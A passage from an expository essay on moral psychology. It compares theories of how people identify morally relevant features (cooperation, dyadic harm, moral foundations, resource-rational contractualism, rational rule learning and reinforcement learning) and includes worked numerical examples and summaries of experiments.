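The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry tries to explain why the list contains the items it does. In *morality as cooperation*, moral rules are solutions to problems that recur whenever people can gain by working together. Curry uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, to identify seven solutions:

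- helping relatives
- helping your group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting prior possession

For example, two people who want the same field could fight over it, but both do better on average if they accept that it belongs to whoever had it first. This gives a reason why possession matters, which a bare list of features does not.

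Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory on ethnographic records of 60 societies. They found 962 cases of people evaluating one of the seven behaviours, and 961 of the evaluations were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration because it showed the thief's bravery, which is also one of the seven behaviours.

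This is impressive evidence that people in very different places approve of the same kinds of behaviour. It doesn't show that the list is complete, because the researchers searched only for the seven items already on it. It also concerns general approval, and an ethnographer may report that people praise bravery without recording what made them see a particular act as brave rather than reckless. As in the reading experiments, researchers had to recognize the features themselves before they could count them.

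The subway case is hard to explain with Curry's theory. The woman with the bags is a stranger who will probably never return the favour, and Joan isn't dividing a resource with her or deferring to her. Curry could treat everyone in the car as a group, or treat offering a seat as the start of an exchange of favours that somebody else may complete. But since the theory allows both descriptions, it needs to explain which one people use. Arbitrary rules are also hard to predict with the theory. Barrett notes that people may care intensely about when or where to perform a ritual, even though the time or place could easily have been different, and that arbitrary norms can evolve if they benefit the group. That fits the idea that morality supports cooperation, but nobody could work out from Curry's seven solutions which time or place a community will treat as important.

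### When nobody seems to be hurt

The theories disagree most clearly about acts that offend people without obviously harming anyone. In one such story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cook and eat it in private. Applied to this case, the theories would pick out different features:

| Theory | Feature it would pick out | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | No battery or homicide | Permissible, unless some other rule applies |
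| Dyadic morality | A victim whom people perceive or supply, such as the community | Wrong to the extent that they perceive harm |
| Moral foundations | Degradation, which concerns purity | Wrong to people who care about purity |
| Morality as cooperation | None of the seven directly, though people may see the dog as family | Permissible, unless the act seems disloyal |

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*) presented stories like this to 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of custom or personal preference, but most other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong. Among participants who condemned the acts, emotional reactions predicted the verdicts better than beliefs about harm did. This favours moral foundations theory over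 the idea that all moral judgments follow a template of perceived harm.

Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) replied in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* with five studies, which found that people perceive victims in supposedly harmless wrongs and that these acts automatically bring harm to mind. Participants reported more victims under time pressure. If people invented victims only to justify themselves afterwards, they should have reported fewer, because they had less time to think. Similarly, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many participants who read Haidt's best-known story, about a brother and sister who have sex once and suffer no ill effects, didn't believe that the sex was harmless.

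These results are a serious problem for anyone who takes "harmless" stories at face value, because participants may not accept that nobody was hurt even when the story says so. However, the results don't show that perceived harm comes first. People may condemn an act because they see a victim, or they may see a victim because the act already seems wrong. Seeing a victim quickly is consistent with both explanations.

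Completion makes the problem worse for dyadic morality as a theory of how people identify morally relevant features. Eating a dead dog and eating a ham sandwich both lack an obvious human victim. If people supply a victim only for the dog, something about that case must have prompted them, and the template doesn't specify what. It could be disgust or knowing that others disapprove. Schein and Gray do allow influence in both directions over time. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* describes a "dyadic loop", in which people discuss an act, come to see more harm in it and become more polarized. However, this doesn't explain what starts the loop.

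The finding that intentions matter less for disgusting acts also counts somewhat against a single template. If people judged eating the dog exactly as they judge an assault, it is unclear why the agent's state of mind should matter less. A defender could fit the finding into the formula by changing *k* or the weight of *A* for disgusting acts, but the theory would then need to distinguish disgusting acts from others, which is close to what moral foundations theory claims.

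### Whether moral judgments have anything in common

The disagreement about the dog suggests that people may respond to harm in one case and to something unrelated in another. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley (2014) make a broader claim in *Are Moral Judgments Unified?* They argue that no important property is common to moral judgments and distinguishes them from other judgments. They consider six candidates:

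- *Content*: what the judgments are about, such as harm.
- *Phenomenology*: what making one feels like.
- *Force*: how strongly it motivates or overrides other concerns.
- *Form*: its logical structure, such as applying to everyone alike.
- *Function*: what it is for, such as helping people cooperate.
- *Brain mechanisms*: which processes in the brain produce it.

Each has exceptions or also fits judgments that aren't moral. For example, condemning an assault and condemning a private act that offends someone don't seem to have harm in common. Morality's function may be to support cooperation, but traffic rules and table manners also have that function. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley conclude that scientists should study narrower groups of moral judgments and stop generalizing from a few examples to all moral judgments.

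A theory that explains moral judgments about trolley problems might not explain those about queues, just as a theory of how people recall their last birthday would not explain how they remember to ride a bicycle. Both abilities are called memory, but brain damage can destroy one and spare the other.

In *Moral Judgment as a Natural Kind* (2015), Victor Kumar argues that moral judgments form a *natural kind*, a category whose members resemble one another for some underlying reason, so that learning about some helps us predict others. He argues that when people judge an act morally wrong, they tend to think of the wrong as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. Hitting a classmate, for example, seems wrong even if the teacher permits it and even at a school in another country, whereas wearing pyjamas to class seems wrong only if there is a rule against it. Kumar allows that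 some moral judgments lack some of these properties, as long as the four reliably occur together.

The evidence for that cluster comes largely from experiments in which children and adults distinguish moral rules from conventions, and it is open to dispute. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, found that people were more willing to accept the whipping of a sailor when the story was set centuries ago. So at least some judgments about harm may depend on the time and the local rules. Barrett adds that communities often moralize conventions, and considers it an open question what, if anything, unites judgments of moral wrongness. A loose cluster can have exceptions like these, but with enough of them it stops being useful for prediction.

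Kumar's reply would not give a unified account of how people identify morally relevant features, even if it succeeded completely. His four properties describe how people think of an act once they have judged it wrong. Someone could regard both an assault and eating the dog as serious, objective wrongs after responding to quite different features in each.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's conclusion would not rule out a unified account either, since the same process of attention could contribute to many different judgments, much as eyesight helps people both read and catch balls. It does make a single list of moral features less likely. If they are right, a theorist could defend using moral grammar for battery, foundations for disgust and cooperation for property, but would still have to explain how a person recognizes which kind of case they are facing.

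## Agreement as the source of relevance

According to Levine, Chater and colleagues in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024), people judge most moral cases by trying to work out what everyone affected would agree to. If people do ask this same question about most cases, the difficulty of telling one kind of case from another would largely disappear.

*Contractualism* is a family of philosophical theories in which the right arrangements are those that all the relevant parties would accept. Levine and colleagues turn this idea into a theory of how people think. By "resource-rational" they mean that people trade accuracy against time and effort. Having everyone negotiate would be most accurate, but it is usually impractical, so people take shortcuts that tend to produce roughly the same result.

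Resource-rational contractualism is the most explicit recent attempt at unification. Levine and colleagues (2024) argue that following rules and adding up consequences, which psychologists usually treat as rivals, are often both shortcuts to agreement. Their article doesn't define moral relevance, but it suggests that a fact is morally relevant if it would affect what the parties would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed the theory as a guide for AI systems.

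### What bargainers would accept

In the simplest case, two people both gain if they can agree on how to divide something. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers will choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. In an example from Levine and colleagues, two people have ten tokens to divide, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person creates the most money, $20, but the first gets nothing and has no reason to accept. Giving each person five tokens yields $5 and $10, which is the largest product of any split.

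Each person's gain is the amount they get beyond what they would have without a deal. Suppose two people can share $100, but without a deal one gets $40 elsewhere and the other gets nothing. Nash's solution gives them $70 and $30, because this split maximizes the product of their gains, (70 − 40) × 30. The person with the better alternative gets more, whether or not that seems fair.

Levine and colleagues use Nash's solution as an illustration and accept that real bargaining may work differently. They also think people save effort in two ways. People can imagine a negotiation or reuse the result of an old one, and they can settle on a standard that covers many cases. Together these give nine possibilities, shown here for the concert queue:

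| What the agreement covers | Bargain for real | Imagine the bargain | Reuse an old agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Ask the people in the queue | Work out whether they would say yes | Do what people did last time someone was sick |
| How much each person's welfare counts | Protest that nobody cares how you feel | Work out whether the others would feel slighted | Add up gains and losses with the usual weights |
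| Which kinds of act are allowed | Agree on a rule for the queue | Ask what would happen if everyone did it | Follow the rule "Wait your turn" |

Following a known rule takes the least effort, because it requires no thought about the bargain or the consequences. Levine and colleagues expect people to make more effort when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect a new bargain would suit them better. Early in the COVID pandemic, for example, many people followed broad standards such as wearing a mask at all times. Later they made exceptions, such as lowering the mask on a plane to take a sip of water.

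These predictions are a serious attempt to specify when people use each shortcut. But *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), one of 27 published commentaries on the article, argues that the process people use depends not only on computational capacity but also on their preferences among kinds of judgment and the persistence of habitual ones.

The word "unusual" is also a problem, because every evening at a concert venue is unusual in countless ways. Only someone who has already identified the sickness as relevant can tell that this evening calls for more thought.

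### What if everyone did it?

The researchers have tested three of these shortcuts in some detail. One is universalization, which Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and others studied in 2020 using a story about overfishing. One person fishing with a very powerful hook makes little difference, but if everyone does it, the fish die out and everybody suffers. No rule covers the hook, so people cannot judge whether using it is acceptable from a rule or from the effects of one person's fishing.

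In their model, the chance that someone judges the act acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *n* is the number of people who would like to do the act. U(*n*) is how good things would be if all of them did it, and U(0) is how good things would be if nobody did. The constant τ controls how strongly judgments respond to the difference between U(*n*) and U(0). The constant β sets the value of P when all *n* people could do the act without harm, which is 1/(1 + exp(β)).

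With invented values of τ = 1, β = −2 and U(0) = 10, the formula gives these results:

| People who would like to use the hook | U(n), invented | Chance of "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 |

The fisher does the same thing in every row, with the same small effect on the lake. The rows differ in how many other people would like to do it, even if none of them ever does. Someone who considered only existing rules and the effects of this one act would have no reason to notice that number. According to Levine and colleagues, many people spontaneously make judgments that fit the logic of universalization, which is good evidence that this number can be relevant to them, though it is an unusual kind of fact.

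However, the researchers supplied the outcomes. Kwon and colleagues find that people's estimates of what would happen if different numbers of people used the hook differ from the outcomes the experimenters had predicted, and wonder what people are taking into account. People might, for example, doubt that the fish would die out as suddenly as the story implies. Even in a short story written to contain one morally relevant number, people may be responding to something the researchers left out.

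The result also depends on how broadly someone describes the act, as it did with "skipping the queue" and "skipping the queue when about to be sick". Levine and colleagues partly explain how broad a rule should be. A rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on 7 May may never be wrong, but it is useful at most once. The rule "Don't do anything!" applies everywhere, but it is wrong whenever somebody ought to act. Good rules lie between these extremes, where the effort they save outweighs the mistakes they cause.

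That is a sensible way to compare descriptions, like deciding which obstacles in a maze are worth keeping in mind. But to count a rule's mistakes, we have to know which cases it gets wrong, and therefore which omitted facts are relevant.

### Damage to a neighbour's house

In other cases people imagine negotiating over a single act, which Levine and colleagues call *virtual bargaining*. You are hungry, and a colleague who is out of the office keeps granola bars in her desk. Whether you may take one depends on what she would say if you could ask. Similarly, the law lets a doctor operate on an unconscious crash victim because the doctor can presume the victim would consent.

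Levine and colleagues tested the idea by asking people about someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. A strict property rule would forbid this whatever the sum. A welfare calculation would allow it if the total gain exceeded the total loss, even if the neighbour got nothing. Virtual bargaining would allow it if the neighbour received a share large enough that he would have agreed. The researchers report that virtual bargaining fitted participants' judgments better than either the rule-based or the welfare-based account.

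Kwon and colleagues give the formula for these property cases:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(offer − β·comp)))

P is again the chance of "acceptable". *offer* is the amount a stranger offers Hank to do the damage, and *comp* is the cost of undoing that damage. The constant β (unrelated to the β for universalization) is the number of dollars the stranger must offer per dollar of damage before opinion is evenly split. The constant γ controls how sharply opinion shifts around that point.

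In one vignette, a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbour's house. Suppose that new windows cost $2,000, β is 1.5 and γ is 0.001, all invented figures. The exponent is then −0.001 × (1,000 − 3,000) = 2, so P is 1/(1 + *e*²), or 0.12. Raising the offer to $3,000 makes P 0.50, and $5,000 makes it 0.88.

Bargaining theory explains why the size of the offer should matter. If the offer is $1,000, no payment from Hank could leave both him and the neighbour better off. If it is $5,000, Hank could give the neighbour $3,500, which would pay for the windows and leave each of them $1,500 ahead.

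But the neighbour's share, which would secure his agreement, doesn't appear in the formula. The size of the offer presumably stands in for it, because a bigger offer leaves more to share. The formula is also unreliable outside the cases it was built for. If the offer and the damage are both zero, it gives 0.50, although hardly anyone would object to Hank doing something harmless without payment.

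In some versions of the story, the stranger threatens the life of Hank's son. Any reader would immediately pick out the threat as relevant, but the formula has no term for it. A researcher could count the son's life as part of the offer, and the prediction might then be excellent, but the researcher, not the formula, would have recognized that the threat was relevant.

### Exceptions in the queue

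Levine and colleagues use the third line of experiments, the queue-jumping study by Awad and colleagues, to make a point about what rules are for. A customer who received the wrong coffee may usually go straight back to the counter, while a customer in a big hurry may not. They point out that mutual benefit alone doesn't explain this very well, since skipping ahead might help both customers equally. The queue's specific function, which is to share out both the waiting and the coffee, explains it better. The customer with the wrong order has already waited, while the one in a hurry wants coffee without waiting.

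This gives a reason for the study to code both whether a person wants the main thing and whether they have already waited. Kwon and colleagues note that the queue model extends the *conditional preference network*, a diagram of how preferences about one variable depend on the values of others. Such a network suits features whose significance changes from case to case. For example, wanting coffee can count against a customer who has just walked in but not against one who has already queued for it.

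The models predict verdicts well when people supply the inputs. Kwon and colleagues took people's own ratings of the features in the queue, property and pool cases and fed them to the two models, with a plain regression for the pool. The predictions matched the majority verdict about 88 percent of the time, and the predicted share of people who would accept an act was off by 8 percentage points on average. (A language model can supply the ratings instead, with somewhat less accurate results.)

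The queue study doesn't explain how people know what a queue is for, since hardly anyone has told them. Levine and colleagues propose that people reason backwards from a rule to the agreement that would explain it. In their example, you visit a village where anyone may take as much water as they like from a nearby well, but only one bucket a week from a distant one, or one a day if they are pregnant or sick. You would probably infer that the distant well has less water, that its water is better, and perhaps that it carries fewer germs.

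The theory's best suggestion about how people discover relevant features is that they work backwards from a rule to the preferences behind it. If the summer camp had banned cannonballing only while the art tent was open, a child could infer that the camp was protecting the art from splashes, and so that jumping quietly is no excuse. But Levine and colleagues themselves call it critical to test whether people infer others' preferences from rules in this way.

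### What the concert queue would agree to

The theory is hard to apply to the stranger who is about to be sick. Suppose that the stranger gains 10 by going first and each of the five people in the queue loses 1. If they bargained on the spot and the queue acted as one party, Nash's solution would have the stranger pay 7.5 for the place. If the stranger were more desperate and stood to gain 30, the price would rise to 17.5. The stranger's urgent need would be relevant mainly because it would let the queue charge more. People who let a stranger in this state go first don't seem to be thinking this way.

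The result looks much better if they bargain in advance over a rule. Suppose six people know that one of them will fall ill at some concert, and each is equally likely to be the one. A rule that lets the sick person go first gives each an average gain of (10 − 5)/6, or about 0.83, so all six should accept it. If the person at the back just wants to get to the bar, and going first is worth only 3, the average is (3 − 5)/6, or about −0.33, and they should refuse. Levine and colleagues suggest that a similar society-wide bargain might explain why people favour equal treatment even when one side has an advantage.

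This account sorts the twelve facts listed for the concert queue fairly well. The sickness and the longer wait affect what the six would accept, but the jacket and the surname don't, because nobody's interests depend on them. An empty toilet upstairs matters if it reduces the value of going first from 10 to, say, 2, since the six would then refuse. The small child who cannot hold on has the same kind of claim, so the six might prefer a rule that puts the most urgent need first.

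The approach may also explain why people disagree about whether the drinking matters. Someone who never drinks can expect to lose from a rule that gives drunk people priority, while someone who often drinks can expect to gain. If people think this way, teetotallers should be more likely than drinkers to count the drinking against the stranger. That seems plausible, but so does the simpler explanation that teetotallers disapprove of drunkenness.

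### Where the parties and their interests come from

Before these calculations could begin, someone had to specify the six people, what each of them wanted and the two rules to choose between. Specifying these is a large part of identifying the morally relevant features.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They ask "Who is in on the bargain?" and leave the answer to future work. It is unclear, for example, whether children get a say when their parents decide who will collect them, or whether other countries get a say when one country sets its carbon policy. At the concert, the parties might include the cleaner, who would have to deal with the mess, and a child standing out of sight behind a parent. A person who forgets the cleaner has missed a relevant feature, and bargaining among the remaining parties will not reveal it.

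The same is true of interests and options. John cannot imagine bargaining with the woman on the subway unless he has already noticed her discomfort and thought of standing up.

The theory could still make the search easier. Joan could ask what each passenger might want from her, instead of asking whether each fact about the subway car is morally relevant. She would never have to dismiss the advertisements, because no passenger has an interest in them that she could affect. Much of the problem would then be working out what other people want, which psychologists already study and model. But the theory doesn't explain why she considers the standing woman rather than the man asleep opposite, or how she infers from a tight grip on a bag that the woman wants to sit down.

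Reasoning backwards from rules has a similar gap. The visitor to the village thinks of germs because sick people may take extra water and the visitor already knows that germs make people sick. A visitor who had never heard of germs would need a different explanation. So people using this method start with a rule that somebody has already stated and choose among explanations they have already thought of.

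Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, complain that the model "starts too late in the process", because people have to find reliable partners before a contract can do them any good. Their complaint applies at least as strongly to feature identification, since none of the theory's three formulated models starts from a description in which the relevant features haven't already been picked out. The theory does better than most on two of the four requirements, because it covers many unlike kinds of case and gives reasons why a feature counts in one and not in another. It can also predict some errors, since a person who relies on a rule will tend to overlook whatever the rule leaves out.

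### Parties who cannot bargain, and deals that seem wrong

People also care about some who could never negotiate, such as infants, who have no bargaining power. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgments their theory cannot easily explain, including those about animals and people not yet born. He adds that they overstate how many judgments rival theories cannot explain.

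The target article contains some possible answers. Levine and colleagues say that the duty to care for one's own children comes from evolution and falls outside their theory. Concern for distant strangers might come from stretching an agreement beyond its original purpose, as when a shopkeeper treats a tourist who will never return as courteously as a regular customer. This concern might also be a way to show others that one would be a good partner.

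These answers are reasonable for tourists but less convincing for animals. Someone who sees a dog shut in a hot car will probably pick out its distress at once. If that person is extending an agreement with other people to cover the dog, the theory needs to explain what makes the dog similar enough. The obvious answer is that the dog can suffer, but then suffering is relevant whether or not the sufferer can agree to anything.

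Unequal bargaining power is a more direct challenge, because the parties can bargain and the result still looks wrong. Levine and colleagues describe a worker who accepts terrible pay and conditions for lack of a better option. Both sides gain compared with no deal, and Nash's solution favours the stronger side, yet many people think the arrangement immoral. Levine and colleagues say that agreement may not be able to explain this judgment, though they point out that many people are also drawn to the libertarian view that a mutually acceptable deal is nobody else's business.

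Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two bargaining outcomes that are rational in Nash's sense. More than 80 percent judged one of them immoral, and this was also the most common judgment of the other. The results show that an outcome can be the rational bargain and still seem wrong to people, though two scenarios can't show how often this happens. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, conclude that contractarian models need standards of fairness beyond strategic self-interest.

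If they are right, the suggested definition of relevance is incomplete. Levine and colleagues could add that the bargain must be fair, or that nobody may know in advance which position they will occupy, as in the calculation about the six concert-goers. Such a condition considerably improves the theory's predictions. However, deciding what the bargainers may not know means deciding which of their characteristics, such as wealth or desperation, should make no difference. The theory would then contain a judgment about moral relevance that did not come from any bargain.

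For some people and some subjects, negotiating at all is offensive. Ullman doubts in *Non-negotiable problems for a negotiation framework of morality* that the approach applies to close relationships with friends and family, which make up much of moral life. A parent who worked out what a sick child could offer in return for care would seem to have misunderstood the situation. Levine and colleagues can answer that the agreements are often implicit and people usually apply an old standard without thinking of it as a bargain. This protects the theory from the objection that family life doesn't feel like haggling, but also makes the agreement harder to detect.

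### Purity and the problem of testing the theory

The family who cook and eat their dead dog don't seem to have broken an agreement with anyone. Levine and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't explain why people condemn victimless acts, such as consensual incest and eating certain foods. They note that André and colleagues have proposed an evolutionary version of contractualism that does cover supposedly harmless wrongs. But that version explains the judgments through evolution, so it wouldn't show that anyone judging the family considers what people would agree to. A large group of judgments, including those that moral foundations theory assigns to purity, therefore needs another account of which features people pick out.

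It is honest to state these exclusions, but they make the theory harder to test. One commentary has "the question of falsifiability" in its title. A judgment that fits an imagined bargain supports the theory, but one that doesn't may come from evolution, from stretching an old agreement or from a part of morality that the theory doesn't cover. Unless the theory's boundaries are fixed beforehand, it is hard to say what result would count against it.

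The separate models are easier to test. If participants in the house-painting experiment had judged by the property rule alone, the virtual-bargaining model would have failed. But its success supports a claim about only one kind of case, and a similar success for universalization in the fishing story doesn't show that one principle explains both. Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that other theories of morality's purpose, such as forms of consequentialism, could be combined with limited resources in the same way. A consequentialist might treat rules as ways to bring about good outcomes with little effort, and would expect people to follow many of the same rules.

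The two views make different predictions when the best total outcome leaves someone worse off, as could happen if the neighbour got none of the money for his blue house. More experiments like that one would help decide between them.

*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) groups its replies to the commentaries into extensions, challenges and wider applications. It treats the criticism as useful for revising the theory and clarifying its limits, so the 2024 version is unlikely to be the last.

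Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, think revision will not be enough. People experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, not as terms they are free to change, so in their view the article by Levine and colleagues fails to offer a theory of moral cognition at all. Levine and colleagues can accommodate this experience, because they allow that one group may bargain over a rule and another may learn it ready-made. A child who is told to wait her turn may never imagine a negotiation, but she will still notice when somebody pushes in. But if most people learn most of their rules this way, what they notice depends more on how they were taught than on what the parties would agree to.

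## How people learn which features matter

A parent who says "Don't hit your brother" rarely explains whether the rule covers cousins, or whether the child should also stop a friend from hitting him. Children work out such details themselves and apply the rule to people and places the parent never mentioned. Several researchers think children do this with the same abilities they use to learn words or predict how people will behave. If so, people may use a single process to learn that harm, ownership and promises matter, even if these features have nothing in common, and a unified account would describe that process.

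### Doing and allowing

Many moral rules cover what people do but not what they allow. For example, failing to stop a thief usually doesn't break the rule against stealing. Parents seldom explain this limit, and nativists such as Mikhail conclude that children are born with some of the distinctions they need. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), argues that children can infer this limit by general-purpose statistical reasoning.

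Nichols's main tool is the *size principle*. When two hypotheses both fit the evidence and one covers only part of what the other covers, the smaller one is more probable, other things being equal. May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* gives the example of a friend who secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than five. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

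A child can reason about rules in the same way. Suppose a narrow rule forbids dropping litter, and a wide rule forbids both dropping it and leaving other people's litter on the ground. If there are five kinds of dropping and five kinds of leaving, the narrow rule covers five kinds of case and the wide rule covers ten. A parent objects to four cases, and all four are droppings. If the parent's examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the wide one. The four together favour the narrow rule by

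(1/5)⁴ ÷ (1/10)⁴ = 2⁴ = 16 to 1

A child who started with no preference should now be 94 percent sure of the narrow rule. After one example, the child should have been only 67 percent sure (odds of 2 to 1). A single scolding for walking past an empty can would rule out the narrow rule.

Nichols explains the distinction between intended harms and side effects similarly. In May's example, a child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing the classmate will cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a learner who hears only about intended harms should infer the narrower rule, which forbids only those. This is one way people could learn Mikhail's doctrine of double effect.

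The figure of 16 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption that the sample is random. Parents may find it easier to notice a child dropping a wrapper than a child walking past one. If nine in ten scoldings would be about dropping even under the wide rule, four scoldings about dropping favour the narrow rule by only 1.5 to 1. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols's account allows for wide rules, but children need evidence to learn them.

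### What people infer from a few examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, applied the size principle, which researchers already used to explain how children learn words, to moral distinctions. In their experiments, people who saw one violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. One example is weak evidence for that inference, as the litter case shows, so participants probably already expected rules to take this form.

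People expect a new rule to be about what they do rather than what they allow. This expectation might be innate, but *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that people learn it from the rules they have already met, most of which concern what they do. Such a generalization about what rules are usually like is called an *overhypothesis*. In one study, participants who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a further rule also prohibited allowing than participants who had learned three rules against producing one. In another study, three such rules shifted the expectation more than one did. In a third, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

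These studies show that the expectation responds to evidence, which makes it plausible that people learned it. But an innate expectation could also respond to evidence, so the studies don't settle where it came from.

People also have to decide about acts that no rule mentions. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants inferred that unmentioned acts were allowed if they had learned what was forbidden, and forbidden if they had learned what was permitted. They were less likely to infer that an act was allowed if it might be harmful. They evidently identified the harm without a rule about it, so their knowledge that harm matters must have come from elsewhere.

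People must sometimes learn whether location is morally relevant. A child might hear that marrying a cousin is wrong and later find that people elsewhere disagree. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report that people use the level of agreement about a moral claim as evidence about whether it is true everywhere or only relative to something.

People also have to learn whether a rule depends on group membership. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite a report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. To study how people learn such limits, they showed adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually of two invented kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each kind wore ribbons. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers, all of one kind, and learned that each was breaking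 a rule. They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer of the other kind was breaking it too.

The model compares a rule that applies to one kind with a rule that applies to everyone, and initially treats the two as equally likely. If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a strange coincidence for all four rule-breakers to come from a small minority. In all, 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight took part, though the children did only two versions of the task.

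| Rule-breakers' kind, as a share of the island | Model's probability that the rule covers the other kind | Adults who said it does | Children who said it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The middle row is the 16-to-1 case, where the examples swayed adults far less than the model predicts. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out favouring rules that cover everyone. They may, but no single starting preference fits the adults' answers, because it would have to be about 2 to 1 in the bottom row, 10 to 1 in the middle and 240 to 1 in the top. Some participants may have guessed, or people may not treat four examples from one source as four separate pieces of evidence. Adults respond to group size in the direction the size principle predicts, but much less strongly than it implies.

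When the rule-breakers belonged to the smallest minority, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other kind more often than seven- and eight-year-olds did (66 percent of the time versus 38 percent). This counts against the idea that children automatically assume a rule applies only within one group.

### Values attached to actions and to outcomes

Children also learn from reward and punishment. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2013 that moral judgment draws on two ways of assigning value. Researchers had already distinguished the two in *reinforcement learning*, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from good and bad results. *Action-based value* attaches directly to a kind of act because of how such acts have turned out before. *Outcome-based value* comes from predicting an act's results and judging how good or bad they would be.

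Consider a boy whom adults scold whenever he hits someone. A standard formula for updating an action's value is

new value = old value + *a* × (result − old value)

where *a* is the speed of learning. If *a* is 0.5 and each scolding counts as −10, the value of hitting falls from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. The boy needs no idea why hitting is bad.

One day his friend is choking, and a slap on the back might help. A slap is a kind of hitting, so its action-based value is still −8.75, but the choking changes its outcome-based value. If the slap has a 60 percent chance of clearing the airway, clearing it is worth 100, and the pain is worth −5, the outcome-based value is 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55.

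Two actions can differ in action-based value even when a calculation of outcomes rates them the same. For example, the footbridge and switch cases are alike if only lives are counted, but most people have learned that pushing others is bad and haven't learned this about flipping switches. Cushman can therefore explain why people judge the two cases differently without Mikhail's rule about battery as a means.

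May reports Nichols's objection that people learn rules such as "Respect your elders" from what their parents tell them, rather than from good and bad experiences, which is how a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner. May thinks both processes are probably at work. Parents say "Don't lie" without mentioning the exceptions, and children gradually discover that white lies go unpunished and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

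Both kinds of value depend on how the boy describes the situation. His bad experiences are with hitting, so they affect his view of the slap only if he sees it as hitting and not as first aid. To judge the slap by its outcome, he has to know that a slap can clear an airway and care whether his friend can breathe.

### Judging as sorting

Cillian McHugh and colleagues think moral judgment consists of this kind of sorting. On their view, called *moral judgment as categorisation*, judging an act wrong means putting it in the category of morally wrong things, by the same general processes people use to sort animals or furniture. The category has no fixed definition, and context affects what people put in it. A judgment becomes quick and stable after someone has sorted similar cases the same way many times.

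This fits the evidence that moral judgments may share no single feature. It would also help explain why people immediately condemn an ordinary assault but disagree about a family that eats its dead dog, since few people have practice judging cases like that.

But people who sort cases by resemblance need a way to decide which resemblances matter. The sick stranger at the concert resembles a commuter who pushes onto a bus, because both go ahead of people who arrived earlier. The stranger also resembles a patient whom a nurse sees early in an emergency department, because both need help quickly. Someone who chooses the second comparison has already judged that the need for help matters. Guarini's networks learned resemblances like these from verdicts, but only among features he had supplied.

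### Learning whose interests count

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offer a model of how people learn to trade off different people's interests. The learner sees other people's choices and works out what principles would explain them. According to the model, the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*'s welfare is

α(*i*, *j*) = φ(*i*, *j*) + Σ *w*ₚ *f*ₚ(*i*, *j*)

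Here *f*ₚ(*i*, *j*) is 1 if a certain relation *p* holds between the two people and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ₚ is how much *i* cares about that relation. The term φ(*i*, *j*) covers any special attachment, such as love. There are six relations:

- being oneself
- being kin
- belonging to the same group
- both being people
- having a relationship of mutual help
- belonging to the same wider network of cooperators

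In an invented example, Joan gives a weight of 0.3 to kin, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to people in general. Her brother, who belongs to her group, gets all three weights, which add up to 0.6, and a stranger from another group gets 0.1. She will probably choose a benefit of 5 for her brother over a benefit of 20 for the stranger, because 0.6 × 5 is 3 and 0.1 × 20 is 2. If the stranger stood to gain 40, Joan would probably help the stranger, because 0.1 × 40 is 4.

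An observer can reason backwards from choices like these to the weights that make them likely. Because the weights belong to relations and not to individuals, the observer can then predict how Joan will treat a cousin who has never come up before. The model is *hierarchical*, which means that the observer estimates what is typical of a group as well as what each member cares about, so evidence about one member helps the observer estimate what the others care about.

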